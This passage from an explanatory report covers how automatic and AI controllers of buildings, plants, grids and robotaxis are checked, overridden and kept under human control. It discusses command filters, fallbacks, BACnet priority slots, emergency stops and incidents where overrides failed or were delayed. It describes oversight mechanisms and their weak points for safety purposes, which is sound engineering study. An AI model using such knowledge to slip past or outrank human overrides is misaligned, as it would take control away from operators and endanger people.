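Software can also reject a command because of its predicted effect. Every five minutes, the system that Luo and colleagues tested generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the limits on commands. A group of neural networks then predicted what each would do. The system rejected a combination if

μ + ασ > u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is how much the networks disagreed, α is a caution factor and u is the limit. For example, if the networks predict water at 6.8 °C on average with a spread of 0.3, and α is 1, the system treats the result as 7.1 °C and rejects it under a 7 °C limit. Disagreement between the networks therefore counts against a command.

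The check is only as reliable as the model's predictions. In early versions of the model, the predictions often did not depend on the proposed settings at all. These versions were trained on records in which the conventional controller rarely varied its settings, so the weather and the building's load were enough to predict well. Their average error seemed acceptable, but their predictions could not be used to distinguish good commands from bad ones. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predictions with what cooling engineers expected. Anyone who relies on a simulation to approve commands needs a test of this kind.

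Correcting commands before execution can also work better than training an AI to avoid bad ones. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a cooling system that first learned by imitation and then had its unsafe commands corrected. It broke temperature limits far less often than a system that only received penalties during training, and it still saved substantial power.

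### Human approval and automatic fallback

Some commands should require a person's approval even if they pass every automatic check, chiefly those that are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, an AI might adjust a reservoir's pumps within set limits without asking, but need an engineer's approval to release water in a drought.

For everything else, designers can let the AI act and take control away if results get worse. A cooling plant might switch to its fallback controller when the chilled water rises above 8 °C, and let the AI resume only after the water has stayed below 7 °C for an hour. The gap between the two thresholds stops control from switching back and forth every few minutes.

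The fallback also takes time to work. Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the AI and the conventional controller, and discarded the first two hours of data after each switch so that one controller's effects would not distort the other's results. A threshold therefore has to leave room for conditions to keep worsening for a while after the switch.

### Google's data-centre cooling, 2018

The best-known system to combine these checks cools Google's data centres. In 2016, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and Google built an AI that recommended settings, which staff reviewed and applied themselves. Two years later, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reported that a new version was controlling the cooling directly under staff supervision.

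Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest against safety limits that the data-centre operators have set. It then sends the best actions from the cloud to the site, where the local control system checks them against its own limits. The local check still works if the cloud software is faulty, but it would not catch a mistake in both sets of limits.

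Other safeguards apply once the AI is in control. The cloud and the plant stay in constant contact, and the system monitors whether the AI breaks a safety limit. If it does, the system automatically moves control to a neutral state, smoothly so that settings do not jump. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time and return to the site's conventional rules, and a human command always takes priority over the AI's. Gamble and Gao count eight safety mechanisms in all. They do not report how many times any of them stopped a bad command, so their account does not show how the design performed in a failure.

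The reported gain in cooling efficiency grew from 12 percent at launch to about 30 percent nine months later. Efficiency was measured as electricity used per unit of cooling, so the data centres did not necessarily use 30 percent less electricity overall. The gain is also relative to the sites' own past performance, so other changes at the sites during those months could explain part of it.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics faulted Google's earlier claim that the 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 percent, because it lacked peer review and reproducibility.

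The later experiments by Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane provide better evidence. In each three-month experiment, the team alternated daily between the AI and conventional controllers and compared hours with similar weather and demand. The AI saved 9 percent of energy on the campus and 13 percent in the commercial building. Engineers had tuned the conventional controllers beforehand, which made them harder to outperform. The AI kept measurements within their limits about as often as the conventional controllers did.

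Adoption since then looks limited. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the Trane work as two live experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout. For data centres, *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working facility in 2025. But *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes this kind of learned control as still "in its early stages" at production scale.

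### The joint guidance of December 2025

On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, most of them responsible for cybersecurity, published advice on AI in operational technology. In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the US agency that heads the list, they recommend most of the checks described above. They want operators of critical infrastructure to limit the AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They also ask operators to:

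- set safe operating bounds, and thresholds at which control returns to a non-AI system;
- keep a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control;
- test the AI on separate equipment before trying it on the live system;
- agree with vendors on when operators can switch AI features off;
- add AI failures to emergency plans, including how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies leave each operator to decide how far a temperature may drift before the fallback takes over and which commands need approval. This is reasonable for guidance that covers both dams and traffic lights, but two operators could follow it and end up with very different protection. Following the guidance is also voluntary. According to its disclaimer, the document does not "impose requirements", though existing legal duties remain in force.

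### Language-model agents in 2026

Language models can produce a plausible setpoint without calculating it, which makes independent checks more important. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies, published up to March 2026, of language models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. It rates none as ready for industry to adopt, three as close to ready and 63 as suitable only for research.

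Of the 15 studies on control, 12 used only simulation and one used past data from a real building. The other two came from a single project, Office-in-the-Loop, in which a language model issued temperature settings in a real office for about seven and a half weeks. The project reported large energy savings of 47.9 percent with people still in the loop, but in only one office.

None of the control prototypes had a formal layer of constraints between the language model and the equipment. Neubauer and colleagues argue that instructions in a prompt cannot enforce physical limits. They call for hard-coded limits outside the model, a fallback controller or human override that works without it, and human review before anyone carries out a safety-related output. Many of the studies used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do. A more capable model would still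 need a constraint layer to catch its remaining mistakes.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) built a system that checks AI commands for chemical process equipment before they take effect. After a fault, one AI agent picks a route back to normal operation and another turns it into commands. The system simulates the commands on a model of the plant. Conventional code then checks the simulated result against operating limits, maximum rates of change and interlocks, which are rules that block dangerous combinations of settings. If the commands fail these checks, the agents receive a description of the problem and try again. If they find no acceptable plan in time, a conventional safety system takes over.

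The team tested this only in simulation, with two small OpenAI models. On a unit with four tanks, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from the fault in all 50 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 41. (The published totals of 60 and 51 out of 60 apparently include ten runs without a fault.) On a chemical reactor, GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 28 of 30 runs and GPT-4o-mini in 23. GPT-4o-mini did worst when a cooling valve was stuck nearly closed, succeeding in only 4 of 10 runs.

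For the reactor, Vyas and colleagues counted a run as a failure whenever the fallback took over, even if the plant kept running, so in many of these failures the check stopped an unacceptable command. A bigger weakness is that a simulation can test commands only against faults that engineers have modelled, so a harmful command could pass if the fault is unfamiliar.

For power grids, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model should interpret requests and call trusted engineering software, but never calculate physical quantities itself. A separate check tests each answer before an operator sees it. If the answer fails, the system retries a limited number of times or reports that it has no valid answer. This check controls what the operator reads, so breakers and transformers still need their own protection. In one case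 study, an agent looked for ways to fix the overloads and other violations that follow when part of a grid fails. It fully repaired 17 of 39 cases and cut the total number of violations by 52.3 percent.

A reviewer also needs the power to cancel an action. Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026), in *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, had language models manage a simulated wheat field, where fertiliser cannot be removed from the soil once applied. One agent proposes an action, and a second reviews it and can raise or lower the amount of fertiliser or water, but cannot cancel the action. A final rule-based check blocks invalid amounts but would not stop a permitted dose that is unnecessary.

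| Work | Equipment or process | Check before the action | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-in-the-Loop, reviewed by Neubauer and colleagues | Office heating and cooling | People in the loop, no formal constraint layer | One real office |
| Vyas and colleagues | Mixing tanks and a reactor | Simulation and fixed rules, with a fallback | Simulation only |
| Rojas and colleagues | Grid analysis and car charging | Trusted software and a check on its answer | Datasets and grid models |
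| Kaushik and colleagues | Wheat growing | A second AI agent and fixed rules | Simulation only |

The real-world test had the weakest automatic check. The systems with explicit checks have not yet been tested with worn valves, faulty sensors or staff who change settings by hand.

### What the checks cost

Tight limits can rule out good commands along with bad ones. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that Google gave up some energy savings by keeping its AI to a narrow operating range, but do not estimate how much. In the Trane experiments, Luo and colleagues found several times that the AI would have done the same thing as the conventional controller if its limits had allowed it. At other times the limits contradicted each other and left the AI with no permitted command. The engineers had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

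Narrow limits also restrict what an AI can learn. Lazic and colleagues trained one model on three hours of deliberately varied settings within a safe range, and another on a week of records from conventional controllers, whose settings varied far less. In tests of about a day each, the first model kept the server floor near its targets at about 6.5 percent lower cost than the second. Engineers also have little evidence about whether a wider range would be safe if the AI has only worked within a narrow one.

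Approving commands takes time. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need more than nine and a half hours to review them. People who face that many requests may start to approve them without looking, a problem known as approval fatigue. At Google, operators told the developers that carrying out the AI's recommendations took too much effort and supervision, so the developers automated that step. In their account of this, Gamble and Gao do not report that anyone approved recommendations carelessly, so it is evidence of the workload but not of worse decisions.

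Asking for approval only when a command looks suspicious reduces operators' work but creates false alarms. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter flags it along with 2 percent of the harmless ones. The operator then gets about 21 requests per 1,000 commands, about 20 of them false alarms. CISA and the other agencies warn that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

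Whether a command should wait for approval depends on how quickly the delay does harm. Suppose one command in 200 is wrong, a wrong command costs £10,000, and a reviewer catches 80 percent of them. Review then prevents an average loss of £40 per command. If each minute of delay costs £2, review is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 20 minutes, ignoring the reviewer's pay. In an emergency where each minute costs £500, review would have to take less than five seconds.

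Automatic checks can also be too slow. In simulations by Vyas and colleagues, recovery took 33 to 52 seconds on average, which they consider acceptable for slow processes but not for equipment that must respond in milliseconds. The relays that disconnected customers in the British power cut of 2019 acted at a grid frequency that engineers had set years earlier, in effect approving the disconnections in advance.

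Designers can give other protective actions the same advance approval and exempt them from rate limits and minimum off times, but they then have to decide which actions count as protective. Stopping an overheating pump is usually safe, but it may be dangerous if the pump is cooling a hospital. After the same power cut, trains were left waiting for technicians, so approval rules may need emergency exceptions too.

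## How a person takes control back from an automatic controller

When a wrong command passes every check and reaches the equipment, someone needs a way to replace it. Engineers have built overrides into fans, valves, traffic signals and circuit breakers for decades, and most work the same way whether the command came from an AI, a timer or another person. The field cases below come from ordinary building automation.

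### The hand-off-auto switch

The simplest override in a building is a three-position switch on the control panel of a fan or pump. In Auto, the motor follows the building's control system. In Off, it stops. In Hand, it runs at a speed that someone sets at the panel. An AI usually adjusts the motor through the control system, so turning the switch to Off or Hand cuts off both the AI and the ordinary schedule.

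Overriding only the fan can do damage, because pressure builds up in the ductwork if the fan runs at full speed while the dampers, the flaps that open and close the air ducts, stay shut. *Variable Frequency Drive (VFD) Control of Fans* (2025), a US National Institutes of Health bulletin on laboratories and animal research buildings, therefore requires a mechanism that opens the dampers when the switch is set to Hand. The dampers close when it is set to Off. Safety devices can still stop the fan in Hand, and a fireman's override takes priority over the switch in every position.

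Fire crews may also have their own panel. An equipment manual's page on the *Firefighter Smoke Control Station* describes on-auto-off switches for fans and open-auto-close switches for dampers. A large building could need hundreds of switches, so the manual suggests one for each smoke zone.

### The BACnet priority array

In a large building, several programs and people may command the same fan over a network. BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment, resolves conflicting commands with a list of 16 slots called a priority array. Each controllable output, such as the fan's speed, has its own array. A person or program commands the fan by writing a value into a slot, and the fan follows the value in the lowest-numbered filled slot.

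Bushby, Newman and Applebaum (1999), in *GSA Guide to Specifying Interoperable Building Automation and Control Systems*, list the standard uses:

| Slot | Use |
|---|---|
| 1 | Manual life safety |
| 2 | Automatic life safety |
| 5 | Critical equipment control |
| 6 | Minimum on and off times |
| 8 | Manual operator |
| 3, 4, 7 and 9 to 16 | Free for the building's designer to assign |

The sender of a command releases it by writing NULL, an empty value, into the same slot. A command sent without a slot number goes into slot 16, according to Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*. If all 16 slots are empty, the output takes a default value, called Relinquish_Default in BACnet, according to OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*. Bushby and colleagues advise designers to specify this default for every output.

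For example, suppose a fan's default speed is 30 percent. An AI writes to slot 12, an operator to slot 8 and the fire system to slot 2.

| Time | Event | Slot 2 | Slot 8 | Slot 12 | Fan speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | AI asks for 45% | empty | empty | 45% | 45% |
| 14:10 | Operator finds the room stuffy and sets 70% | empty | 70% | 45% | 70% |
| 14:20 | Fire system starts extracting smoke | 100% | 70% | 45% | 100% |
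| 14:25 | AI lowers its command | 100% | 70% | 35% | 100% |
| 15:00 | Fire system releases the fan | empty | 70% | 35% | 70% |
| 15:30 | Operator releases the fan | empty | empty | 35% | 35% |
| 16:00 | AI releases the fan | empty | empty | empty | 30% |

The AI's command at 14:25 had no immediate effect, but it stayed in the array. So when the operator released slot 8 at 15:30, the fan dropped to 35 percent instead of returning to 45 percent, its speed when the operator took over. If the operator had released slot 8 during the fire, the fan's speed would not have changed until 15:00, when the fan would have switched directly from the fire system's command to the AI's. If someone shut the AI down without clearing slot 12, the fan would stay at 35 percent until a higher-ranking command arrived.

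Whether the operator's setting stays in force depends heavily on which slot the installer gives the AI. If the AI, like the operator, writes to slot 8, each new command replaces the previous one, so an AI that acts every five minutes would overwrite the operator's setting within five minutes. In slot 7, the AI would outrank the operator. The array ranks commands only by slot number, regardless of whether a person or a program sent them.

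A BACnet device can help operators find out who is in control because it records the source of the command in each priority slot. In an official interpretation, ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that publishes the BACnet standard, explained how this works and confirmed that the priorities apply to commands from inside the device as well as those that arrive over the network.

BACnet uses slot 6 for equipment that is either on or off. When a pump starts, its controller can hold "on" in that slot for a minimum running time to limit wear. Because the order of the slots is fixed, an operator's "off" in slot 8 has to wait until that time ends, but an "off" from the fire system in slot 2 takes effect at once.

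An override can also seem to work when it has not. An addendum to the standard (ASHRAE, 2024) defines a toggle command that turns lights on if they are off and off if they are on. If a higher-ranking command is in force, the device treats the toggle as successful but leaves its array of ranked commands unchanged. A phone app that relied on this response could tell a tenant that the lights had changed when they had not.

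### Software overrides and hardwired overrides

A value in slot 8 is a software override, so it works only while the network and the controller's program are running. A hand switch wired straight to the motor still works after the controller has crashed.

Software overrides can also fail because the controller's program overwrites them. Schneider Electric's *Forcing a value from the BACnet front-end will be overridden* (2018) describes a program that set an output once every second, so a value forced from the operator's screen lasted a second at most. The company's remedy was to rewrite the program to check for an override before setting the output.

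Some old equipment does not accept network commands reliably. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*, report on software that finds and corrects faults in 44 buildings. In one case, an older controller did not accept the software's commands. They suspect that someone had disabled low-priority writes to protect a memory chip that wears out after a limited number of changes.

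Hardwired overrides have a different weakness, because a switch that bypasses the controller also bypasses any temperature limits, rate limits and minimum off times programmed into it. If a safety device has to work with the switch in Hand, as NIH requires, engineers must connect it to stop the fan without relying on the controller.

People elsewhere in the building may also not know that someone has used the switch. BACnet has an "overridden" flag to show this. According to the manual page on *Status_Flags*, the displayed value of an output with this flag no longer represents the physical output. The screen might show the AI's setting of 45 percent while the fan runs at 70 percent. An AI that reads only the displayed value would then mistake the effects of running the fan at 70 percent for those of running it at 45 percent.

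Such warnings may need extra work to set up. According to a Schneider Electric support note, the central computer for one older type of controller can detect that a hand-off-auto switch has left Auto only if someone has created a monitoring point for the switch. Priva's *Manual overrides* describes a more convenient arrangement, in which staff can press override buttons on some hardware modules and see all active overrides on one screen.

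### Returning to automatic control without a jolt

When a person hands a valve back to its controller, the valve can move suddenly even if nothing is broken. This happens because of how most heating and cooling controllers calculate their commands.

With the simple radiator controller u = K(r − y), the valve closes when the room reaches the setpoint, so in cold weather the room settles below the temperature that people asked for. Engineers fix this by adding a second term, which keeps growing for as long as the room is too cold:

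u = K·e + I, where e = r − y and I changes at the rate Kᵢ·e.

This is proportional-integral control, and I is the integral term. Granderson and colleagues report that heating and cooling systems overwhelmingly use it.

Suppose K is 25 percent per degree and Kᵢ is 10 percent per degree per hour. The room is steady at its setpoint of 21 °C with the valve 40 percent open. The error e is zero, so the integral term I must be 40 percent. A technician then overrides the valve to 20 percent to investigate a noisy pipe. The room cools to 19 °C and stays there for three hours.

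If the controller keeps calculating while the technician holds the valve at 20 percent, it detects that the room is 2 degrees too cold and raises its command, with no effect on the valve. Ignoring the time the room takes to cool, the integral term I grows by 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, from 40 to 100. Engineers call this integral windup. When the technician switches back to automatic, the controller's command is 25 × 2 + 100 = 150 percent, and the valve jumps from 20 percent to fully open.

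After the jump, the room overheats, so occupants who were too cold because of the override become too hot once it ends. When the room gets back to 21 °C, the integral term I is still at least 100, so the valve stays fully open. I falls only while the room is too warm. Bringing it from 100 back to 40 takes 6 degree-hours above the setpoint, for example six hours at 22 °C. The extra windup during warming makes this take longer.

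The usual solution is tracking. During the override, the controller receives the valve's actual position and adjusts I so that its own calculation gives the same answer:

I = u_actual − K·e = 20 − 25 × 2 = −30.

When the technician releases the override, the controller's output is 50 − 30 = 20 percent. The valve is already at 20 percent, so it doesn't jump, which is called bumpless transfer. The integral term, I, then rises by about 20 percentage points an hour, and the valve opens gradually.

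| | Proportional term | Integral term | Command on return | Valve movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without tracking | 50% | 100% | 150% | 20% to 100% at once |
| With tracking | 50% | −30% | 20% | None at first |

Many controllers track the valve gradually instead of matching it exactly, using

dI/dt = Kᵢ·e + (u_actual − u)/Tₜ,

where Tₜ is a time that the engineer chooses. With Tₜ at six minutes, or 0.1 hours, the controller's calculation in this example settles at 22 percent, so the valve moves by only 2 percentage points on return. A shorter Tₜ makes the jump smaller. The same formula prevents windup when a valve is already fully open and cannot obey a request for more.

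A smooth return can leave the people in the room cold for longer, because with tracking the valve starts at 20 percent. A designer could instead restore the old value of I, 40, which would immediately open the valve to 90 percent and warm the room sooner. This would be reasonable for a radiator, but not for a steam valve that might damage pipes if it opened suddenly.

Switching from automatic to manual can also cause a jolt. If the controller is holding a valve at 40 percent and someone left the manual dial at 80 percent last winter, selecting manual moves the valve to 80 percent at once. Designers can avoid this by making the manual setting follow the valve during automatic control, which is easier with a number on a screen than with a physical dial. NIH similarly requires motor drives to take control of a fan that is still spinning and bring it to the right speed without stopping it first.

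Releasing many overrides together can also cause problems outside the building, because electricity demand can surge as it does after a power cut. In one test that Granderson and colleagues describe, software cut a building's demand by about 500 kilowatts by raising the cooling setpoints in many rooms. The average setpoint rose from about 21.5 °C to just under 24 °C over about 45 minutes. Starting at 8 pm, the software lowered the setpoints gradually to avoid a surge.

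### Traffic signals

A traffic-signal cabinet in the United States usually has a police panel behind a small separate door. An officer with the key can use a few switches but cannot reach the timing settings. One switch turns the lamps off, and another sets them flashing. Many panels also have a manual mode, in which the officer presses a button to end one green and start the next. The officer can hold a green for a long queue, but the controller still times the yellow light and any pause in which every direction is red, so that the junction can clear.

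In flashing mode, drivers typically see flashing yellow on the main road and flashing red on the side road, or flashing red in all directions. A separate device flashes the lamps, and relays disconnect them from the normal controller, so the mode still works if the controller has failed or an AI has sent it a useless timing plan. A flashing junction usually handles fewer vehicles than a working signal, so this override creates queues on busy roads.

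Another safeguard, the conflict monitor, works without anyone at the cabinet. It is an independent device that measures the voltage on the wires to the lamps, so it checks what the signals are actually showing, even if the controller commanded something else. The installer specifies which pairs of signals may be green together. Eight signals make 28 pairs. If a forbidden pair is green at the same time for about half a second, the monitor switches the junction to flashing until someone resets the monitor. In Britain, the signals go dark instead.

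The conflict monitor takes priority over the controller, any AI that writes the controller's plans and the officer at the panel. It detects only electrical faults and dangerous combinations of lights, so a person has to notice bad decisions. The monitor would not react if the right-turn light in Shanghai turned red for a row of parked bicycles, because a red light conflicts with nothing, or if an AI kept a side street waiting for ten minutes.

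### Power grids

A circuit breaker in a substation commonly has a local/remote switch. In Remote, the breaker follows commands from the control centre. When a crew member selects Local, it responds to the panel beside it instead, which shuts out the control centre and any AI that works through it. An AI that runs on a computer inside the substation may still be able to operate the breaker, depending on which commands the designers chose to block. Protective relays can normally trip the breaker in either mode, because a short circuit still has to be cut off.

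It makes sense to give priority to the person nearest the equipment because that person can see whether anyone is touching it. But selecting Local does not make a line safe to work on. The crew still has to disconnect the line, lock the switches open and connect it to earth.

Operators may also have to stop a breaker from closing by itself. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, such as those caused by lightning or by a branch that brushes the wires and falls. After the breaker trips, an automatic recloser waits, often between a fraction of a second and several seconds, and closes it again. If the fault is still there, the breaker trips again, and after a few attempts the recloser leaves it open. Reclosing spares customers long outages, but it could kill someone working close to a live line. Operators therefore block it before such work starts, so that if a worker's tool causes a short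 circuit, the breaker opens and stays open.

To take back control of a power line, an operator may have to block several automatic functions, not only the AI. If the operator switches off an AI and opens a breaker to keep a damaged line dead, a conventional program that restores supply after faults might detect customers without power and feed the same line from the other end. The operator needs to know everything that can energise the line before anyone approaches it.

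### Emergency stops

An emergency-stop button, the override that most people recognise, does not always cut the power immediately. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, defines three stop categories. In category 0, the machine loses power at once and coasts to a halt. In category 1, the controller stops the machine under power and then cuts the power. In category 2, the machine stops but the power stays on. Emergency stops may use only category 0 or 1. Releasing the button must not restart the machine, which needs a separate start command.

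A large fan might coast for a minute after a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, while in a category 1 stop its drive could brake it in ten seconds. Category 1 is much better for someone with a sleeve caught in the belt, if the drive works. If the drive is faulty, category 0 is more dependable. The choice depends on how likely the designer thinks the drive is to fail and how much harm the extra seconds could do.

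Some equipment is dangerous to stop. A safe state is a condition in which engineers can leave a system without causing harm, and for a smoke-extraction fan in a burning building that usually means running. ABB's *Fireman's override* describes a key-operated mode that overrides all other inputs to the fan drives, so that firefighters can remove smoke or maintain the air pressure that protects a stairwell. According to ABB, this mode also keeps the drives running longer than normal modes do. ABB sells these drives, but the reason for keeping the fans running does not depend on its products.

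In some systems, a single button that cuts all power would be a poor way to stop an AI. A driverless car moving at speed needs power for its steering and brakes, and a laboratory may need its exhaust fans to keep fumes away from staff. It is safer to have one control that switches to a simpler fallback controller without AI, and another that stops the machine. An operator who distrusts the AI's fan speeds can then switch off the AI and keep the ventilation running.

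### Forgotten overrides

Operators often mean an override to last an hour and then go home without releasing it. The equipment may still run well enough that nobody complains. *From fault-detection to automated fault correction* (Pritoni, Lin and colleagues, 2022) treats "override not released" as a separate fault from a broken sensor or a badly chosen setpoint.

Cx Associates (2014), an engineering consultancy, found a drive in a chiller plant that an operator had switched from Auto to Hand after a problem during the cooling season. The drive then ran at constant speed, possibly for months. The consultancy suggested an alarm for whenever equipment is in Hand.

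Running a fan faster than necessary is expensive because its power use rises roughly with the cube of its speed. A fan that draws 10 kilowatts at full speed draws about 2.2 at 60 percent. If an operator overrides the controller to run the fan at full speed for an afternoon, but the override stays on for 90 days, the fan uses about 17,000 kilowatt-hours more than it would at 60 percent. At 20 pence per kilowatt-hour, that costs about £3,400. If the override had expired after eight hours, the extra electricity would have cost about £13.

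When equipment on one campus restarted after a power cut, it returned to its optimised settings and dropped the manual overrides that had built up. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on System Efficiency* reports that the load on the chillers then fell by 6 percent and electricity or other energy use in the buildings by 8 to 25 percent, after adjusting for the weather. utiliVisor had optimised the system a few years earlier, so it had an interest in the result. Some of the savings may also have come from the restart clearing other faults.

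Larger studies do not show how common forgotten overrides are. *Improving Commercial Building Operations through Building Re-tuning* (Katipamula and Fernandez, 2020) includes removing manual overrides in a list of 147 possible improvements, drawn up from work in 151 US buildings. The median energy saving of 12 percent reflects whatever mix of improvements each building made. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used fault reports from thousands of machines and found that 40 percent of air-handling units had at least one reported fault on any given day. The study grouped faults by the part or measurement affected, so a valve forgotten in manual mode could be counted with a stuck one.

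Software can look for old overrides by reading the BACnet priority array and flagging any manual command that has lasted longer than a set time. In a field test that Granderson and colleagues report, someone overrode a chilled-water valve shortly after 2 pm, leaving it partly closed. The air had been too warm even with the valve fully open, so the override made the problem worse. The software diagnosed the fault, an operator approved the correction, and at about 9 am the next day the valve opened fully again and the air cooled.

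Pritoni and colleagues tested automatic release of overrides on seven pieces of equipment in two buildings, and it worked each time. Because they had imposed the overrides themselves, the tests did not show whether software can tell a forgotten override from one that somebody still needs, such as a valve kept in manual because it leaks. Granderson and colleagues therefore recommend that maintenance staff have the final say. A search of the priority array can also miss a hand switch on the motor or an override made through a different software setting.

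### Expiry times

An override with an expiry time ends automatically unless someone renews it. In *Operator Task for Desigo Automation*, a building-control feature writes an operator's command to slot 8 and returns the output to automatic after a set time. The override cannot start if a command in slots 1 to 7 is active. The feature uses the automation station's clock, so the override ends on time even if the clock on the operator's computer is wrong.

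Products differ in how long an override lasts if nobody sets a time limit. In one Schneider Electric control system, operators can make overrides permanent unless the installer has configured a maximum duration, according to a company support note. Another of the company's controllers clears a damper override after 10 to 15 minutes unless a person or program renews it. Schneider Electric added the timeout because a technician testing the airflow might disconnect the test tool or forget to release the damper.

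Designers can also put time limits on automatic commands, so that an AI's last instruction does not stay in force after the AI loses contact. In the systems that Granderson and colleagues recommend, the outside software sends a "heartbeat" signal, most often every five minutes, and the building's own program takes over if the signal stops. Johnson Controls' *Network occupancy override timeout* (2024) describes a timer, 15 minutes by default, after which equipment returns to the mode for an occupied building. This may waste energy at night, but it avoids leaving people without heating or fresh air. NIH's fans instead keep running on the last data they received while the control system raises an alarm.

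A delayed command can also overwrite a person's newer decision. One system that Pritoni and colleagues tested sends corrections from the cloud. A device in the building checks that the setting still has the value the software based the correction on. If someone has changed it, the device rejects the correction and logs the reason. Commands also expire if they arrive too late.

Automatic expiry works better for overrides made for comfort or testing than for those that protect against a continuing fault. If an operator overrides an AI because a temperature sensor has failed, and the override expires overnight, the AI will resume control using the same bad reading. A warning before the expiry gives the operator a chance to renew the override. BACnet has a similar warning for lights. When a command keeping them on is released, they can blink and stay on for a set delay before turning off, so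 that anyone still in the room can react.

An override that expires is not safe for a technician working inside a fan, however long it lasts, because the controller could restart the fan when it ends. Before starting work, the technician switches off the fan's power at an isolator and fits a personal padlock, which keeps the power off until the technician removes it.

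## When the override is blocked, overloaded or withdrawn

Even well-made override hardware is useful only if somebody can work it before the damage becomes permanent. An override therefore has to pass a test of time:

detection + diagnosis + command + actuation < time to harm.

Before an override takes effect, somebody has to notice the problem (detection) and work out what to do about it (diagnosis). The command then has to reach the equipment, and the equipment has to respond.

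Suppose an AI wrongly switches off the cooling in the 24 °C room from the earlier example, where medicine spoils above 25 °C. The time to harm is 114 minutes. An alarm set to 24.5 °C sounds after about 56 minutes. The engineer on duty takes 20 minutes to find the cause and one minute to send the command, and the cooling needs another 10 to stop the room from warming. The total is 87 minutes, which leaves 27 to spare. Setting the alarm to 24.2 °C would add 34 minutes to that margin but cause more false alarms. But if the chiller has a two-hour minimum off time that the engineer can't override, the medicine spoils however fast the engineer works.

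The total also has to include waiting, because an engineer who can rescue one storeroom in half an hour can't rescue twenty at once.

In four incidents between 2021 and 2026, people knew something was wrong but could not take control soon enough, or at all. Two involved cars driven by AI, and the other two involved ordinary automation.

| Incident | AI or ordinary automation | Why people could not take control | How long it lasted |
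|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in San Francisco, December 2025 | AI | Too many requests for the remote staff | Several hours |
| Robotaxis in Wuhan, March 2026 | AI | Cars stopped together and help lines failed | Nearly two hours for some passengers |
| School lights in Massachusetts, 2021 to 2023 | Ordinary | No switch and no access to the vendor's server | About 18 months |
| Home thermostats in Colorado, August 2022 | Ordinary | The electricity company had disabled the override | Several hours |

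### San Francisco: too many questions at once

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Hundreds of driverless cars from Waymo, a sister company of Google, were on the streets. These cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go, and waits for a reply. The staff send advice rather than steer, and the car typically then proceeds, as Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains.

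The arrangement worked for the first few hours. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 pm, as Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

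Waymo has not disclosed how many remote staff it had, so the size of the shortage is unknown, but an example shows how delays build up. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute and the cars send 60 a minute for half an hour. The backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600. A car that asks for help at that point waits 15 minutes (600/40), even though the staff have been working at full speed. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 10 a minute and takes another hour to clear.

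A company can staff for average demand if its cars need help at different times, but a blackout makes them need it at the same time. Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. If all of them had been out at once and each had sent one request every 14 minutes, Waymo would have received about 60 requests a minute.

Waiting cars can also make the queue longer, because the cars behind one that blocks a lane may need help too. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff who answer requests in order of arrival may then spend time on a car that can't move until the one in front has gone. Smith suggested that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could create longer delays than the staff shortage alone.

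Other experts initially suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' mobile connections. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the evidence better, because over 96 percent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest by hand. The company logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help, though some had other causes, such as congestion. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars.

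#### The city's calls joined a queue too

Firefighters and ambulance crews needed to get stopped Waymo cars out of their way. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a crew first tries hand signals, then talks to Waymo through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If Waymo can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that the crew can drive it away. The crew's ability to override the car on the spot therefore largely depends on someone at Waymo answering.

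| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation, find a Waymo car blocking traffic and have to move it |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car on the way |
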